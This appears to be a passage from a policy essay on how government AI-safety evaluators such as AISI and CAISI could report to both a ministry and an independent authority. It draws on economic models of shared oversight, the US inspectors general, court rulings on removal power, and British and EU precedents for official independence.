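In Gailmard's model, two legislative committees oversee one agency. The agency carries out a project, and the committees see its total cost but not how much of that cost the agency could have avoided. Each committee can pay for an audit, which reveals the avoidable amount with some probability, and both committees learn what it finds. Gailmard gives the committees the same aims for the agency so that any loss of control comes from having two committees, not from disagreement between them.

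Even so, the committees can miss out on a worthwhile audit, because it would help both but only the one that orders it bears the cost. Suppose each committee would gain 1 from an audit that costs 1.5. Together they would gain 2, which is more than the cost, but neither will order it. The Monkey Cage's *The Oversight of Too Much Oversight* (2013) applies the same idea to government in general, where each overseer may neglect the job in the hope that another will do it.

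Two authorities can both fail to scrutinise an evaluator even when either would find it worthwhile to do so alone. Suppose scrutiny by either authority gives each of them a benefit of 1, but takes effort worth 0.4 from the one that does it. An authority that scrutinises gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An authority that doesn't gets 1 if the other does and 0 otherwise. If the two behave alike and neither can do better by changing its behaviour, both options must be equally good, so each authority must scrutinise with probability 0.6. The probability that neither scrutinises is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

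Economists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. A single authority in the same position would always scrutinise, because it would get 0.6 from doing so and nothing otherwise. Adding a second authority creates a 16% chance that nobody scrutinises. A third would raise that to about 25%.

In the two other equilibria, one authority always does the work and the other never does. The one that works gets 0.6, the idle one gets 1, and neither can gain by changing. Gailmard finds the same pattern in his model and regards these equilibria as the efficient ones, because someone always does the audit and no one duplicates it.

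For an evaluator, though, it matters a lot which authority does the oversight. Gailmard's committees can stand in for each other because they want the same thing, but a ministry that reads every report carefully and then suppresses the unfavorable ones can't stand in for an independent authority. Yet busy legislators may be happy to assume that the ministry is handling oversight, and the ministry will be happy to let them assume it.

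Gailmard shows that better tools can make oversight worse. Suppose an audit costs 0.2 and finds a problem with probability 0.7, and that finding the problem is worth 1 to each authority. If one authority is already auditing, a second audit adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the chance of finding the problem, which is worth slightly more than the audit costs. Both authorities therefore audit, and they find the problem with probability 0.91. Now suppose the audit improves and finds the problem with probability 0.75. A second audit adds only 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, so one authority stops auditing and the chance of finding the problem falls to 0.75.

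Gailmard also finds that a committee's special focus on oversight can make the problem worse. Committees do some work themselves because it brings private benefits, such as publicity or credit for a new policy, but an audit whose benefits everybody shares is easier to leave to others. He cites suggestive evidence from Joel Aberbach's research on Congress, where committees devoted to oversight had the least developed networks for gathering information. But Aberbach also found that new policy proposals tended not to start in these committees, which gave them less use for such networks, so the evidence doesn't prove that they were leaving the work to others.

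Making scrutiny easier is more promising. In the symmetric example, cutting its burden from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the chance that nobody looks from 0.16 to 0.01. Gailmard suggests that Congress may have had a similar reason for greatly expanding its committees' staff in 1946. A report that a committee clerk can understand in an hour might improve an evaluator's accountability more than a second committee would.

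Each authority should also have its own duty. For instance, the ministry might have 30 days to say what it will do about a serious finding, while the independent authority checks a sample of reports against the test records every three months and publishes a note confirming the check. Neither could then assume that the other was doing its work for it, and outsiders could see which had failed. Gailmard mentions party leaders as possible enforcers within a legislature. These duties need an enforcer too, because an authority can ignore a duty if doing so has no consequences.

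### Orders, rivalry and blame

An official who answers to two authorities may get conflicting orders. In the 1980s Congress restricted aid to the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, while President Reagan wanted his national security adviser to keep them alive "body and soul". Officials had instructions from both sides and followed the ones they preferred. The Monkey Cage recounts how they devised a plan to keep funding the contras.

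An evaluator can report to two authorities without taking orders from both. American inspectors general, for example, report to an agency head and to Congress but largely decide for themselves what to audit. An evaluator could have less freedom than that, with the ministry setting the programme of tests and the independent authority having a right to see the results and ask questions. If the ministry told the evaluator to spend the year on fraud, it would have to obey. It would only have to disobey an order to keep something from the independent authority. If the independent authority could also request tests, a limit of, say, 10% of staff time would stop the requests from taking over the programme.

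Bernheim and Whinston's more elaborate solution is to put an intermediary between the principals and the agent. A board, for example, could collect both authorities' demands and give the evaluator a single set of instructions. In their model this works as well as full cooperation, provided the principals can't bypass the intermediary. But if the board also handled the evaluator's findings, anyone who captured it could keep a finding from both authorities, and the correlation would be back to 1. A board might be a good way to decide what the evaluator works on, as long as reports don't have to pass through it.

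Critics also worry that an evaluator could play the two authorities off against each other. It might tell the ministry that Parliament insists on a bigger budget, and tell Parliament that the ministry is underfunding it. It could also send a frank report to whichever authority it wanted to please and a bland one to the other. Sending both authorities the same report on the same day would prevent this, and letting them compare what the evaluator told them would make it harder to play them off over the budget.

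Sharing information is in tension with Gailmard's argument, because it gives each authority more reason to leave the work to the other. Separate duties ease this problem, since the authorities can then talk freely without either being able to claim the other's work as its own. We also shouldn't want to prevent every appeal from one authority to the other. The second reporting line exists so that an evaluator can take a warning to Parliament after the minister has ignored it, even though this is, in a way, playing them off against each other.

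The hardest objection to answer is that having two authorities makes it less clear whom to blame. If nobody acts on a warning and people get hurt, the minister can say Parliament knew, Parliament can say it trusted the minister to act, and the evaluator can say it told them both. If the evaluator reports only to the minister, everyone knows the minister was responsible.

But they know it only if they learn there was a warning. When the evaluator reports to the minister alone, the minister can often avoid blame by saying nothing. A dated record of what each authority received and what it had to do next would make responsibility easier to trace. It wouldn't settle every case. An independent authority might read a secret warning, press the minister to act, and fail because the decision was the minister's. If the warning later came out, the public would probably blame them both, so the authority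 would be wise to put its objection in writing at the time.

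## The rules by which US inspectors general report to two authorities

Most large American departments have an inspector general, who audits the department from the inside and investigates fraud and waste. Inspectors general have reported to both the head of their department and Congress since the Inspector General Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. There are therefore almost 50 years of experience of which pressures the arrangement can withstand.

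The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) recounts that Senator Thomas Eagleton told the Senate in 1978 that independence was the inspectors' "most important" characteristic. But Congress also made them part of the departments they examine. The Inspector General Act, now chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code, requires them to keep both the department's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and deficiencies.

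### What the head of the department can stop

Under the statute, as published on the government site GovInfo, each inspector general works "under the general supervision of the head of the establishment". The head may delegate this role to the officer next in rank, but nobody else in the department may supervise the inspector general. An assistant secretary whose programme is being audited therefore can't give the inspector general orders.

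The next sentence of the Act limits this supervision. Neither the head nor the deputy may prevent the inspector from "initiating, carrying out, or completing any audit or investigation", or from issuing a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) during one. Suppose the Commerce Department's inspector decided to find out why CAISI stopped publishing its test reports. The commerce secretary could tell the inspector that the audit was a waste of time, but couldn't order the inspector to drop it. The secretary could, however, ignore all of the audit's recommendations, because inspectors have no power to enforce them.

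Other provisions make it harder to pressure inspectors indirectly. The Act sets an inspector's salary by a formula and bans cash bonuses, so a secretary can't use pay to reward an inspector for keeping quiet. In the terms used earlier, the ministry can't change the monetary part of *R*, the official's reward for honest reporting. Inspectors also choose their own heads of audit and investigation. They take legal advice from a lawyer who reports to them or to another inspector, so the department's own lawyers can't block an awkward audit just by telling them it's unlawful.

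The bar on stopping audits has exceptions for national security. The Justice Department's inspector is "under the authority, direction, and control of the Attorney General" when an audit needs certain kinds of sensitive information. According to GovInfo's text, this covers current criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The attorney general can forbid such an audit but must then give the inspector written reasons, which the inspector has 30 days to send to Congress. The defence secretary has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector.

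This is a sensible compromise for a department that does most of its work in the open. The attorney general can protect secret information, but she can't easily hide that she stopped an audit. But copying the exception into a law on AI evaluators would be dangerous, because so much of their work concerns weapons and cyber-attacks. A minister could plausibly claim that almost any serious finding threatened national security, and the exception would then cover most of what the rule was supposed to protect.

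### How a finding reaches Congress

Inspectors write a general report twice a year. GovInfo's current text of the law sets deadlines of 30 April and 31 October. An earlier version, HUD OIG's *Public Law 95-42 as Amended* (2019), requires the report to describe significant problems found in the previous six months and what the inspector recommended. The inspector gives the report to the head of the department, who has 30 days to send it to Congress. The head may attach comments but can't change the report.

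Congress may wait up to eight months for the routine report of a problem. If an inspector found one on 1 October, the first day of a reporting period, the report describing it could reach the department's head on 30 April and Congress on 30 May. The version of the Act on OpenJurist, a legal site, gives the head another 60 days to make copies available to the public, which extends the wait to the end of July. Inspectors usually publish individual audits well before then. At the rate AISI has measured, the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would roughly triple in length in eight months.

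For emergencies, the Act provides a procedure known as the seven-day letter. An inspector who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" must report them to the head of the department immediately. The head then has seven calendar days to pass the report to the congressional committees that oversee the department, and may again add comments. The inspector decides whether a problem is serious enough, and the head has no right to send the letter back for reconsideration.

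Congress later wrote a similar rule for problems in the inspectors' own offices. According to legislative notes on CustomsMobile, a reference site, the chair of the inspectors' Integrity Committee must immediately report serious or flagrant problems in an inspector's office to that inspector. The rule partly addresses the question of who oversees the inspectors, although the inspector who runs the affected office is the first to hear about the problem.

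The table puts these duties together with the ones that apply when a president wants to replace an inspector, which come up below.

| Event | Who has to act | Time limit | What the head or president can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly report | The inspector sends it to the head, who sends it to Congress | 30 days for the head | Add comments |
| Serious or flagrant problem | The inspector tells the head, who tells Congress | Immediately, then seven days | Add comments |
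| Attorney general blocks an audit | She gives written reasons, which the inspector sends to Congress | 30 days for the inspector | Stop the audit |
| Removal of an inspector | The president explains it to both Houses | 30 days beforehand | Remove the inspector |
| Compulsory leave | The president explains it to both Houses | 15 days beforehand, or the same day if there is a threat | Keep the inspector away from work |
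| Acting inspector other than the deputy | The president explains the choice to both Houses | 30 days beforehand | Choose somebody from an inspector's office |
| Handover after a removal or leave | The acting inspector lists the office's projects for Congress | Within 15 days | Nothing |

The arrangement is weakest in the first two rows, where both reports reach Congress through the head of the department, who is often the person they embarrass. The law forbids her to withhold them, but she could do so because she receives them first.

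### The complaint that Congress didn't get

The intelligence agencies have a joint inspector general under a separate statute. That statute's rules on removal largely mirror those of the 1978 Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*. The statute also sets out a procedure for whistleblowers, much like the seven-day letter. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to the inspector, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2019 the official in that position held on to a report.

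On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, including a telephone call with its president. The inspector, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire therefore had seven days, until 2 September, to forward it. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, whose Office of Legal Counsel advised that the complaint wasn't an "urgent concern" under the law, because it was about the president's conduct rather than an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On that reading, the deadline didn't apply.

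Atkinson disagreed, but he had no clear right to send the complaint to Congress himself. On 9 September he told the intelligence committees in a letter that a complaint existed, but not what was in it. The House committee issued a subpoena, the press reported the story, and Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late.

The lawyers' argument had some basis in the wording of the statute, and Maguire may have honestly believed he was following the law. But if the head of an agency can ask government lawyers whether a finding belongs in the category he must report, they can free him from the deadline by defining the category narrowly. The lawyers also worked for the same president the complaint was about. Their decision was therefore correlated with Maguire's, in the sense used in the earlier calculation, and consulting them added little protection against a bad decision by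 him.

Atkinson's letter to the committees on 9 September got the complaint moving again. He couldn't reveal the contents, but members of Congress can demand a document once they know that it exists. It would have helped if the law had required him to notify the committees when he sent the complaint to Maguire on 26 August, because they would have learned of it two weeks earlier and Maguire would have known that they were aware of it.

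Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. He gave Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required, but put Atkinson on leave during that period.

### Notice before a dismissal

The president can dismiss an inspector without proving misconduct. In 1981, on his first day in office, Ronald Reagan dismissed all 15 inspectors. Members of both parties objected, and he later renominated five of the inspectors. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, thought the worst damage came from the impression that inspectors were ordinary political appointees, who expect to leave with the president who chose them. Until 2025, later incoming presidents kept the inspectors they inherited.

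Congress added the 30-day notice in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, from then until the end of 2024 presidents removed four confirmed inspectors, one at a time: Barack Obama removed one in 2009, Trump two in 2020 and Joe Biden one in 2024. Some members of Congress objected each time.

We can't judge how independent inspectors were from the low number of dismissals, four in 16 years. An inspector who never upset the president would have kept the job, but so would one who often upset a president who feared bad press. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which audits inspectors decided not to start, which they don't announce.

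Trump's 2020 notice gave little reason beyond a loss of confidence. Judge Ana Reyes later linked such notices to a 2022 change in the law, according to the legal news site Law & Crime. Presidents must now give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". When Biden became the first president to dismiss an inspector under the new rule, he described an investigation into the inspector's conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley still thought the explanation was inadequate.

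The 2022 law also restricted compulsory leave. A president can no longer put an inspector on leave during the last 30 days before a removal, unless he finds that the inspector poses a threat in the workplace. But the wording seems to leave a loophole. A president could give 15 days' notice of leave, start the leave on day 15 and remove the inspector on day 46. The leave would have started more than 30 days before the removal, so it would comply with the law as written, but the inspector would have had only 15 days at work after the notice. The president would have to give Congress detailed reasons for both the leave and the removal, which might deter him.

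Congress also limited who can take over when an inspector leaves. In May 2020 Trump made the head of the federal pipeline safety agency the acting inspector of the Transportation Department. The agency is part of that department, so its head became responsible for auditing an agency he was still running. Under the 2022 rules the inspector's deputy normally takes over. If the president wants somebody else, that person must already be an inspector or have worked in an inspector's office for at least 90 days of the past year. This may be one of the most useful rules in the Act, because a president has less to gain from dismissing an inspector if a close colleague continues the same audits.

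### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The journalist Mike Spector puts the number at "at least 17". All received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the dismissals included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. Trump had not given Congress notice or reasons. Officials then cut off the inspectors' access to their computers and buildings.

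Eight of the inspectors sued on 12 February. They asked for a declaration that the dismissals had no legal effect, an order letting them return to work, and back pay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* summarizes the administration's reply that the law doesn't make a president wait 30 days after notifying Congress. This would be a strange reading of a rule that requires notice "not later than 30 days before the removal", and it wouldn't help a president who had sent no notice.

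On 24 September 2025, Judge Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. Courts order reinstatement only when somebody would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which is harm that money can't repair later. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* explains that if she reinstated them, Trump could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as concluding that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm".

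Reyes's ruling left open whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose these conditions on a president, and whether the inspectors were entitled to other remedies, such as money. She paused the case until the Supreme Court (2026) had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the president's power to dismiss a federal trade commissioner. The Supreme Court ruled in the president's favour on 29 June 2026. On 20 July Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and to arrange a conference for the week of 24 August. As of late July, the docket in the inspectors' case showed no appeal against her refusal to reinstate them.

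The reasoning about harm shows how little protection a notice rule gives. If the president can dismiss an inspector for any reason after 30 days' notice, an inspector dismissed without notice loses at most 30 days' work. If a court eventually awarded each of the eight inspectors a month's pay on a salary of $200,000, the total would be about $133,000, and the president wouldn't pay it himself. That would do little to deter a president who wanted to remove them quickly.

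Congress also lost those 30 days. It wanted the notice so that its members could find out what an inspector was working on and object in time. But the inspectors brought the case, so the judge weighed the harm to them, while Senate Democrats could only file a brief in support. A notice rule would be stronger if the independent authority could enforce it in court, and stronger still if a dismissal without notice had no effect until the notice period was over.

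### How a company divides the two lines

Companies have a similar problem with internal auditors, who are employees and may have to report that the chief executive has claimed false expenses. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes the profession's standards, addresses this by giving the head of audit two reporting lines for different matters. The *functional* line goes to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board approves the audit plan and budget, receives the findings, and has the final say on hiring, firing and paying the head of audit. The *administrative* line goes to the chief executive or another senior manager, who handles matters such as office space, leave and expenses.

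A company's head of audit typically answers to the board on findings and to the chief executive on administration, whereas inspectors general report findings to both the agency head and Congress. The biggest difference between the two systems is probably who can dismiss the auditor. For inspectors general, that power belongs to the president, who is the agency head's boss and can use it even if all of Congress objects. In a company, it belongs to the board, which can also dismiss the chief executive, so a head of audit who upsets the chief executive can keep her job if the board supports her.

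The company model has weaknesses too. Directors may be friends of the chief executive or owe her their seats. Administrative decisions can also affect findings. For example, a manager who refuses to pay for a flight can prevent the audit of a factory in Brazil, even if it is in the board's plan. The board has to hear about such refusals, which is a reason for the auditor to meet it regularly without management present.

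An AI evaluator could report to the ministry administratively and to the independent authority functionally. The ministry would provide the building, payroll and security clearances, while the authority would receive the findings and have a say over the dismissal of the evaluator's head. But the ministry needs the findings too, since it is the one that can warn hospitals or call the developer. Ministers are also entitled to set priorities, which in a company would be the board's job. The rule worth copying is that managers can't dismiss an auditor whose findings embarrass them.

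### What an AI evaluator could borrow

The ban on stopping an audit would adapt well to an AI evaluator. A statute could forbid the minister to halt a test once it had begun or to delay its result. The ban on bonuses, the rule that a deputy takes over after a dismissal, and the handover report would need hardly any change. In that report, the new head would tell the independent authority within 15 days which tests were running when the previous head left.

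The seven-day letter needs two changes. First, the evaluator should send it to both authorities on the same day. If the details are too secret for that, it could tell the independent authority in a dated notice that a report exists and who has it, as Atkinson eventually did. Second, the evaluator should define in advance what counts as a serious finding. "Particularly serious or flagrant" is open to dispute, and the 2019 complaint was held up by a disagreement over a definition. A list of triggers would leave less room for this. For example, a report might be compulsory whenever a model completes AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help. The list would go out of date as models improved, so the evaluator would have to revise it often and tell both authorities what had changed. The evaluator would also need the right to report dangers that weren't on the list.

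The rule that an agency head may comment on a report but not alter it could also apply to developers. A developer might have five days to point out mistakes in a finding, and the evaluator would attach the developer's reply, but the developer could not block the finding.

The law, as published on GovInfo, also requires inspectors general to review existing and proposed laws that affect their department, and to put recommendations in their twice-yearly report. A similar duty for AISI could be valuable but risky. AISI could tell Parliament that a bill's safety test was easy to cheat, even if the minister supported the bill, but it would have to let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable.

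Some of the Act won't transfer to AI evaluators, because they examine outside companies, whereas inspectors examine their own department. An inspector has a legal right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders. AISI and CAISI have no such powers over developers. Even if a law stopped a minister from blocking a test, a developer could still block it by refusing to hand over the model, so the evaluator would need a separate right of access.

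The Act also assumes that the head of the department can fix what the inspector finds. If an inspector finds a department paying pensions to dead people, the secretary can order it to stop. A technology minister who reads that a chatbot gives out recipes for anthrax can't fix the chatbot, and in Britain he can't order the developer to fix it. His comments on the report should therefore cover what the government will do, such as warning the security services or pressing the developer for a date for the fix.

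The Act also offers little protection from industry capture. It was designed mainly to guard against pressure from secretaries and presidents, the people an inspector is likely to embarrass. Fixing an AI evaluator's salary and banning bonuses from the ministry would not stop a developer from influencing her with the prospect of a job.

US inspectors general could still be useful to AI safety in their existing role. The Commerce Department's inspector general can't judge whether a model is dangerous, but can examine how CAISI runs its programmes, because CAISI is part of the department. If someone at CAISI or in the secretary's office hid a test result, the inspector general could investigate without permission from the secretary or any developer.

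## Appointing, directing and removing the head

The Inspector General Act protects inspectors' audits from interference, but it leaves the president free to dismiss the inspectors, as he did in January 2025. A federal court wrote in 1986 that once an official is appointed, the person he "must fear and, in the performance of his functions, obey" is the one who can remove him. The US Supreme Court repeated the remark later that year in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

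If the judges were right, an evaluator that reports to two authorities will pay more attention to whichever one can dismiss its head. Those designing such a body might therefore want to limit the power to dismiss or make two bodies share it. Britain has done this for some officials, but American law now makes it difficult.

### What the US Constitution allows

For 90 years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) when it wanted an agency to be independent of the president. Franklin Roosevelt had sacked William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt gave no cause, although the law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. The Supreme Court reasoned that the commission exercised no part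 of the president's power. For example, when it investigated and reported to Congress, it was helping Congress.

That description would have suited an evaluator well, but the US Supreme Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 because they didn't fit his priorities, which isn't one of the causes for removal listed in the law, and six of the nine justices sided with him.

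Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officials to help him use it. If he couldn't dismiss them, they would be using his power without answering to him, and voters wouldn't know whom to blame for the results. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. He also doubted that independence frees agencies from political influence, since officials who stop fearing the president often become more obedient to Congress.

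Roberts's point about blame holds for an evaluator only if voters learn what its dismissed head had found. His point about Congress is a good reason to be cautious about making a legislature the independent authority, because legislators also favour particular companies.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they objected that no clause of the Constitution deals specifically with removal and that early American writers held more varied views than the majority admitted. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception. On the same day, the court ruled against Trump's dismissal of one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection, while Bomboy's *Supreme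 Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower finding that Trump hadn't let the governor argue her case. Neither reading helps an AI evaluator much, because the court ties the bank's special position to a tradition going back to the country's first national banks, and the American evaluator dates from 2023.

Roberts did leave room for agencies to be independent of the president if they exercise no executive power, including agencies that Congress sets up to help with its own work. He cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. An evaluator that tested models lent by developers and reported its findings to Congress might qualify as such an agency.

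But elsewhere in the same opinion Roberts treats investigation as typically executive. The two passages can probably be reconciled if investigation counts as executive only when the investigator uses the law against somebody. He writes that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, which a voluntary test doesn't do. If Congress let the evaluator demand models and fine companies that refused, the president would have a much better claim to control it. American law may therefore force Congress to choose between an evaluator with strong powers and one whose head the president can't dismiss.

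*Bowsher v. Synar* shows a limit on the powers of an officer whom Congress can remove. The officer in the case was the comptroller general, who leads Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office. The president nominates him from a list drawn up by congressional leaders, but only Congress can start his removal. In 1985 Congress made him responsible for reporting which cuts were needed if the budget deficit was too large, and required the president to order exactly those cuts.

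The Supreme Court struck this down because it put an official Congress could remove in charge of executing a law. Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that Congress was very unlikely to remove a comptroller general. The majority replied that wanting to keep his job was enough to make him subservient, even if Congress never used its power. The court took away his new task but left Congress's power to remove him, so he could continue to audit and report.

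A comptroller general for AI could therefore test models and publish the results, including failures, and the president couldn't fire her for it. But if a law automatically banned every model she failed, her report would become a decision, just as the report on spending cuts did. It would be safer for the law to require the commerce secretary to read the report and decide for himself whether to ban the model.

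Congress could instead leave the evaluator in the Commerce Department and require it to report to both the secretary and a congressional committee. The president could still dismiss its head, but the duty to report to Congress might survive a court challenge to her protection from dismissal. Roberts notes that in earlier cases the court struck down the rule against dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. For example, if Congress gave CAISSI's director a five-year term and a duty to report to Congress, a court could cancel the term and leave the duty in place.

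The duty might itself be challenged. Justice Department lawyers have long argued that Congress can't require an executive official to report to it unless the president's people can review the report first, and in 2008 they applied this argument to a law about the Homeland Security Department's privacy officer. Sending both authorities the same report on the same day would otherwise be the best rule, but in the United States it could face that objection. A notice like the one Michael Atkinson sent Congress in 2019, which said that a complaint existed but not what was in it, might be easier to defend.

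The court also didn't say whether its rule covers "inferior officers", who work under somebody who reports to the president. CAISSI's director might be one, because he works under the head of NIST and the commerce secretary. The Congressional Research Service points out that older cases let Congress limit the removal of some officers appointed by department heads. A law could perhaps forbid the commerce secretary to dismiss CAISSI's director without cause. Nobody yet knows whether the president could then dismiss the director directly, but the president could certainly dismiss a secretary who refused to cooperate.

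### Influence without instructions

By contrast, European Union law requires national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Austria's Data Protection Commission did not meet this standard. Austria thought it was enough that the body's six part-time members had five-year terms and that the law barred anyone from giving them instructions.

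The court disagreed. Its first objection concerned the member who handled the commission's daily business. He was a federal official, and in practice always came from the Chancellery, the department of Austria's head of government. His superior there assessed him and could help or hinder his promotion. Even without orders, the official might do what he thought would please his superior, which the court called "prior compliance". Austria pointed out that the commission itself had decided to give the job to a federal official, but the court replied that this made no difference while he still had a superior elsewhere.

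The commission's office staff were also Chancellery officials, with the same kind of superiors. Part-time members have to rely heavily on their staff, and the Chancellery was one of the bodies the commission was supposed to watch. The Chancellor also had a right to be told about every aspect of the commission's work at any time. Austria argued that this right linked the commission to Parliament and gave him no influence over decisions. The court held that such a broad, unconditional right could let him influence them indirectly.

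However, the court accepted that the commission's money could come through a ministry's budget, as long as the ministry didn't use staff and equipment to influence the commission.

The court did not require proof that the Chancellor had changed a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2012), who supported the case against Austria, summarised an earlier German ruling as holding that the mere risk of outside influence is enough. Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard does not apply here, because it is meant for accusations of capture and the court was judging how an institution was designed.

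The ruling doesn't apply to AI evaluators, and one reason to be less strict with them is that they watch companies, whereas the Austrian commission watched the Chancellery itself. But a ministry that promotes those companies has some stake in the results, and an evaluator's staff can practise prior compliance as easily as anyone else.

The court objected to the Chancellor's right to information because it was unlimited. This objection is the hardest part of the ruling to apply, since an evaluator that reports to two authorities has to tell its ministry what it finds. A statute could specify what the minister receives, such as finished reports and immediate warnings of serious danger, and when he receives it. Suppose a minister hears that a test of a favoured company's model is going badly. He can ring the director while the test is still running and ask whether it is really fair. If he first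 hears about it when both authorities receive the finished report, his call can no longer influence what the report says.

The independent authority may need the raw test logs as well. Giving it access is less dangerous if it has no say over the careers of the people whose logs it reads. If it can help dismiss the director, it should probably get the logs only after the tests end.

A government can also remove an official by abolishing his office. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early by replacing his office with a new authority in 2012. The European Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 2014. *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities* describes the ruling as the third of its kind, after those on Germany and Austria. A statute for an evaluator could give similar protection by providing that the head keeps her post for the rest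 of her term if the government moves or renames the body. This is not a remote possibility, since the British and American evaluators have already had seven names between them.

### Two British officials and the director of AISI

The Comptroller and Auditor General runs the National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending. Under laws of 1983 and 2011, he is an officer of the House of Commons. To propose a candidate, the prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, an opposition MP. The Commons then votes, and the monarch makes the appointment. The term is ten years and can't be renewed. Only the monarch can dismiss him, and only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it.

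The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official economic forecasts that accompany the government's budgets. Its chair depends more on the government than the Comptroller does. The chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, appoints the chair for a five-year term and can dismiss the chair for reasons listed in the 2011 law, such as misconduct. Both decisions need the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee.

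The Comptroller's arrangement gives stronger protection. A government with a large majority could win the Commons vote on his dismissal, but it would also have to win in the House of Lords, where British governments often lose. The Treasury Committee's membership reflects the parties' strength in the Commons, so the governing party will usually have most of the votes, and the correlation between the chancellor's decision and the committee's could be quite high. But the committee has to discuss the case and can question the chancellor in public, which makes a quiet dismissal difficult.

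The committee's veto can stop the chancellor from appointing somebody unsuitable, but it can't make the chancellor offer a good chair a second term. Suppose a chair on £150,000 a year is in the last months of her first term. A second five-year term would be worth £750,000 to her, minus whatever she could earn elsewhere, so she has a financial reason to please the chancellor. The Comptroller's single ten-year term avoids this problem, but ten years is a long time to keep the wrong person in a field that moves as fast as AI. An evaluator might do better with a single term of six or seven years.

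No rule about dismissal can stop an official from resigning. In December 2025 Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned after the office accidentally let people read its budget forecast before the chancellor's speech. The Treasury Committee had no decision to make, because nobody had dismissed him.

The OBR is probably the closer model for an evaluator with two lines of accountability. A ministry has good reasons to want a say in who runs a body that handles military and criminal secrets, and the Comptroller's arrangement gives ministers very little say after the appointment. The evaluator could combine the Comptroller's single term with the OBR's rule that the minister and a committee must both agree to appoint or dismiss the head.

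The laws also set how far anyone can direct these officials. The Comptroller decides what to examine, but must take the Public Accounts Committee's proposals into account. The OBR has discretion over how it does its work, but Parliament has barred it from studying the effects of policies other than the government's. Such a limit is tolerable because anyone can read it in the statute. Ministers who want an evaluator to avoid a subject could also be required to say so publicly, before the evaluator has found anything.

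AISI's director has none of these protections. The institute advertised the post in June 2026 (*Director AISI*) at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. It recruits on merit through open competition, under Civil Service Commission rules. Shortlisted candidates faced an exercise with staff and a panel interview. This process makes it harder for a minister to appoint a friend, but no parliamentary committee has to approve the choice.

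The advertisement states an expectation, binding on neither side, that the new director will stay for three years. It sets no grounds for dismissal. AISI has no statute, so the director has the ordinary rights of a senior civil servant, who can challenge an unfair dismissal and claim compensation but has no protected term. Officials are supposed to manage other officials without ministers' involvement, but a determined minister can have one removed. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, within days of becoming chancellor.

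| Official | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller and Auditor General | The monarch, after a Commons vote on a candidate backed by the prime minister and an opposition MP | Ten years, once only | The monarch, if both Houses ask |
| Chair of the OBR | The chancellor, with a committee's consent | Five years, renewable | The chancellor, for listed reasons and with the committee's consent |
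| Director of AISI | The civil service, after an open competition | None, though AISI expects three years | The civil service, under ordinary employment rules |

A department can also influence a director more gently, through the prospect of promotion. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in August 2025. According to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* page, he was then responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities". There is no sign that he earned the promotion other than by doing his job. But his successors could see that a good relationship with the department might lead to a bigger post there, the kind of link that troubled the court in the Austrian case.

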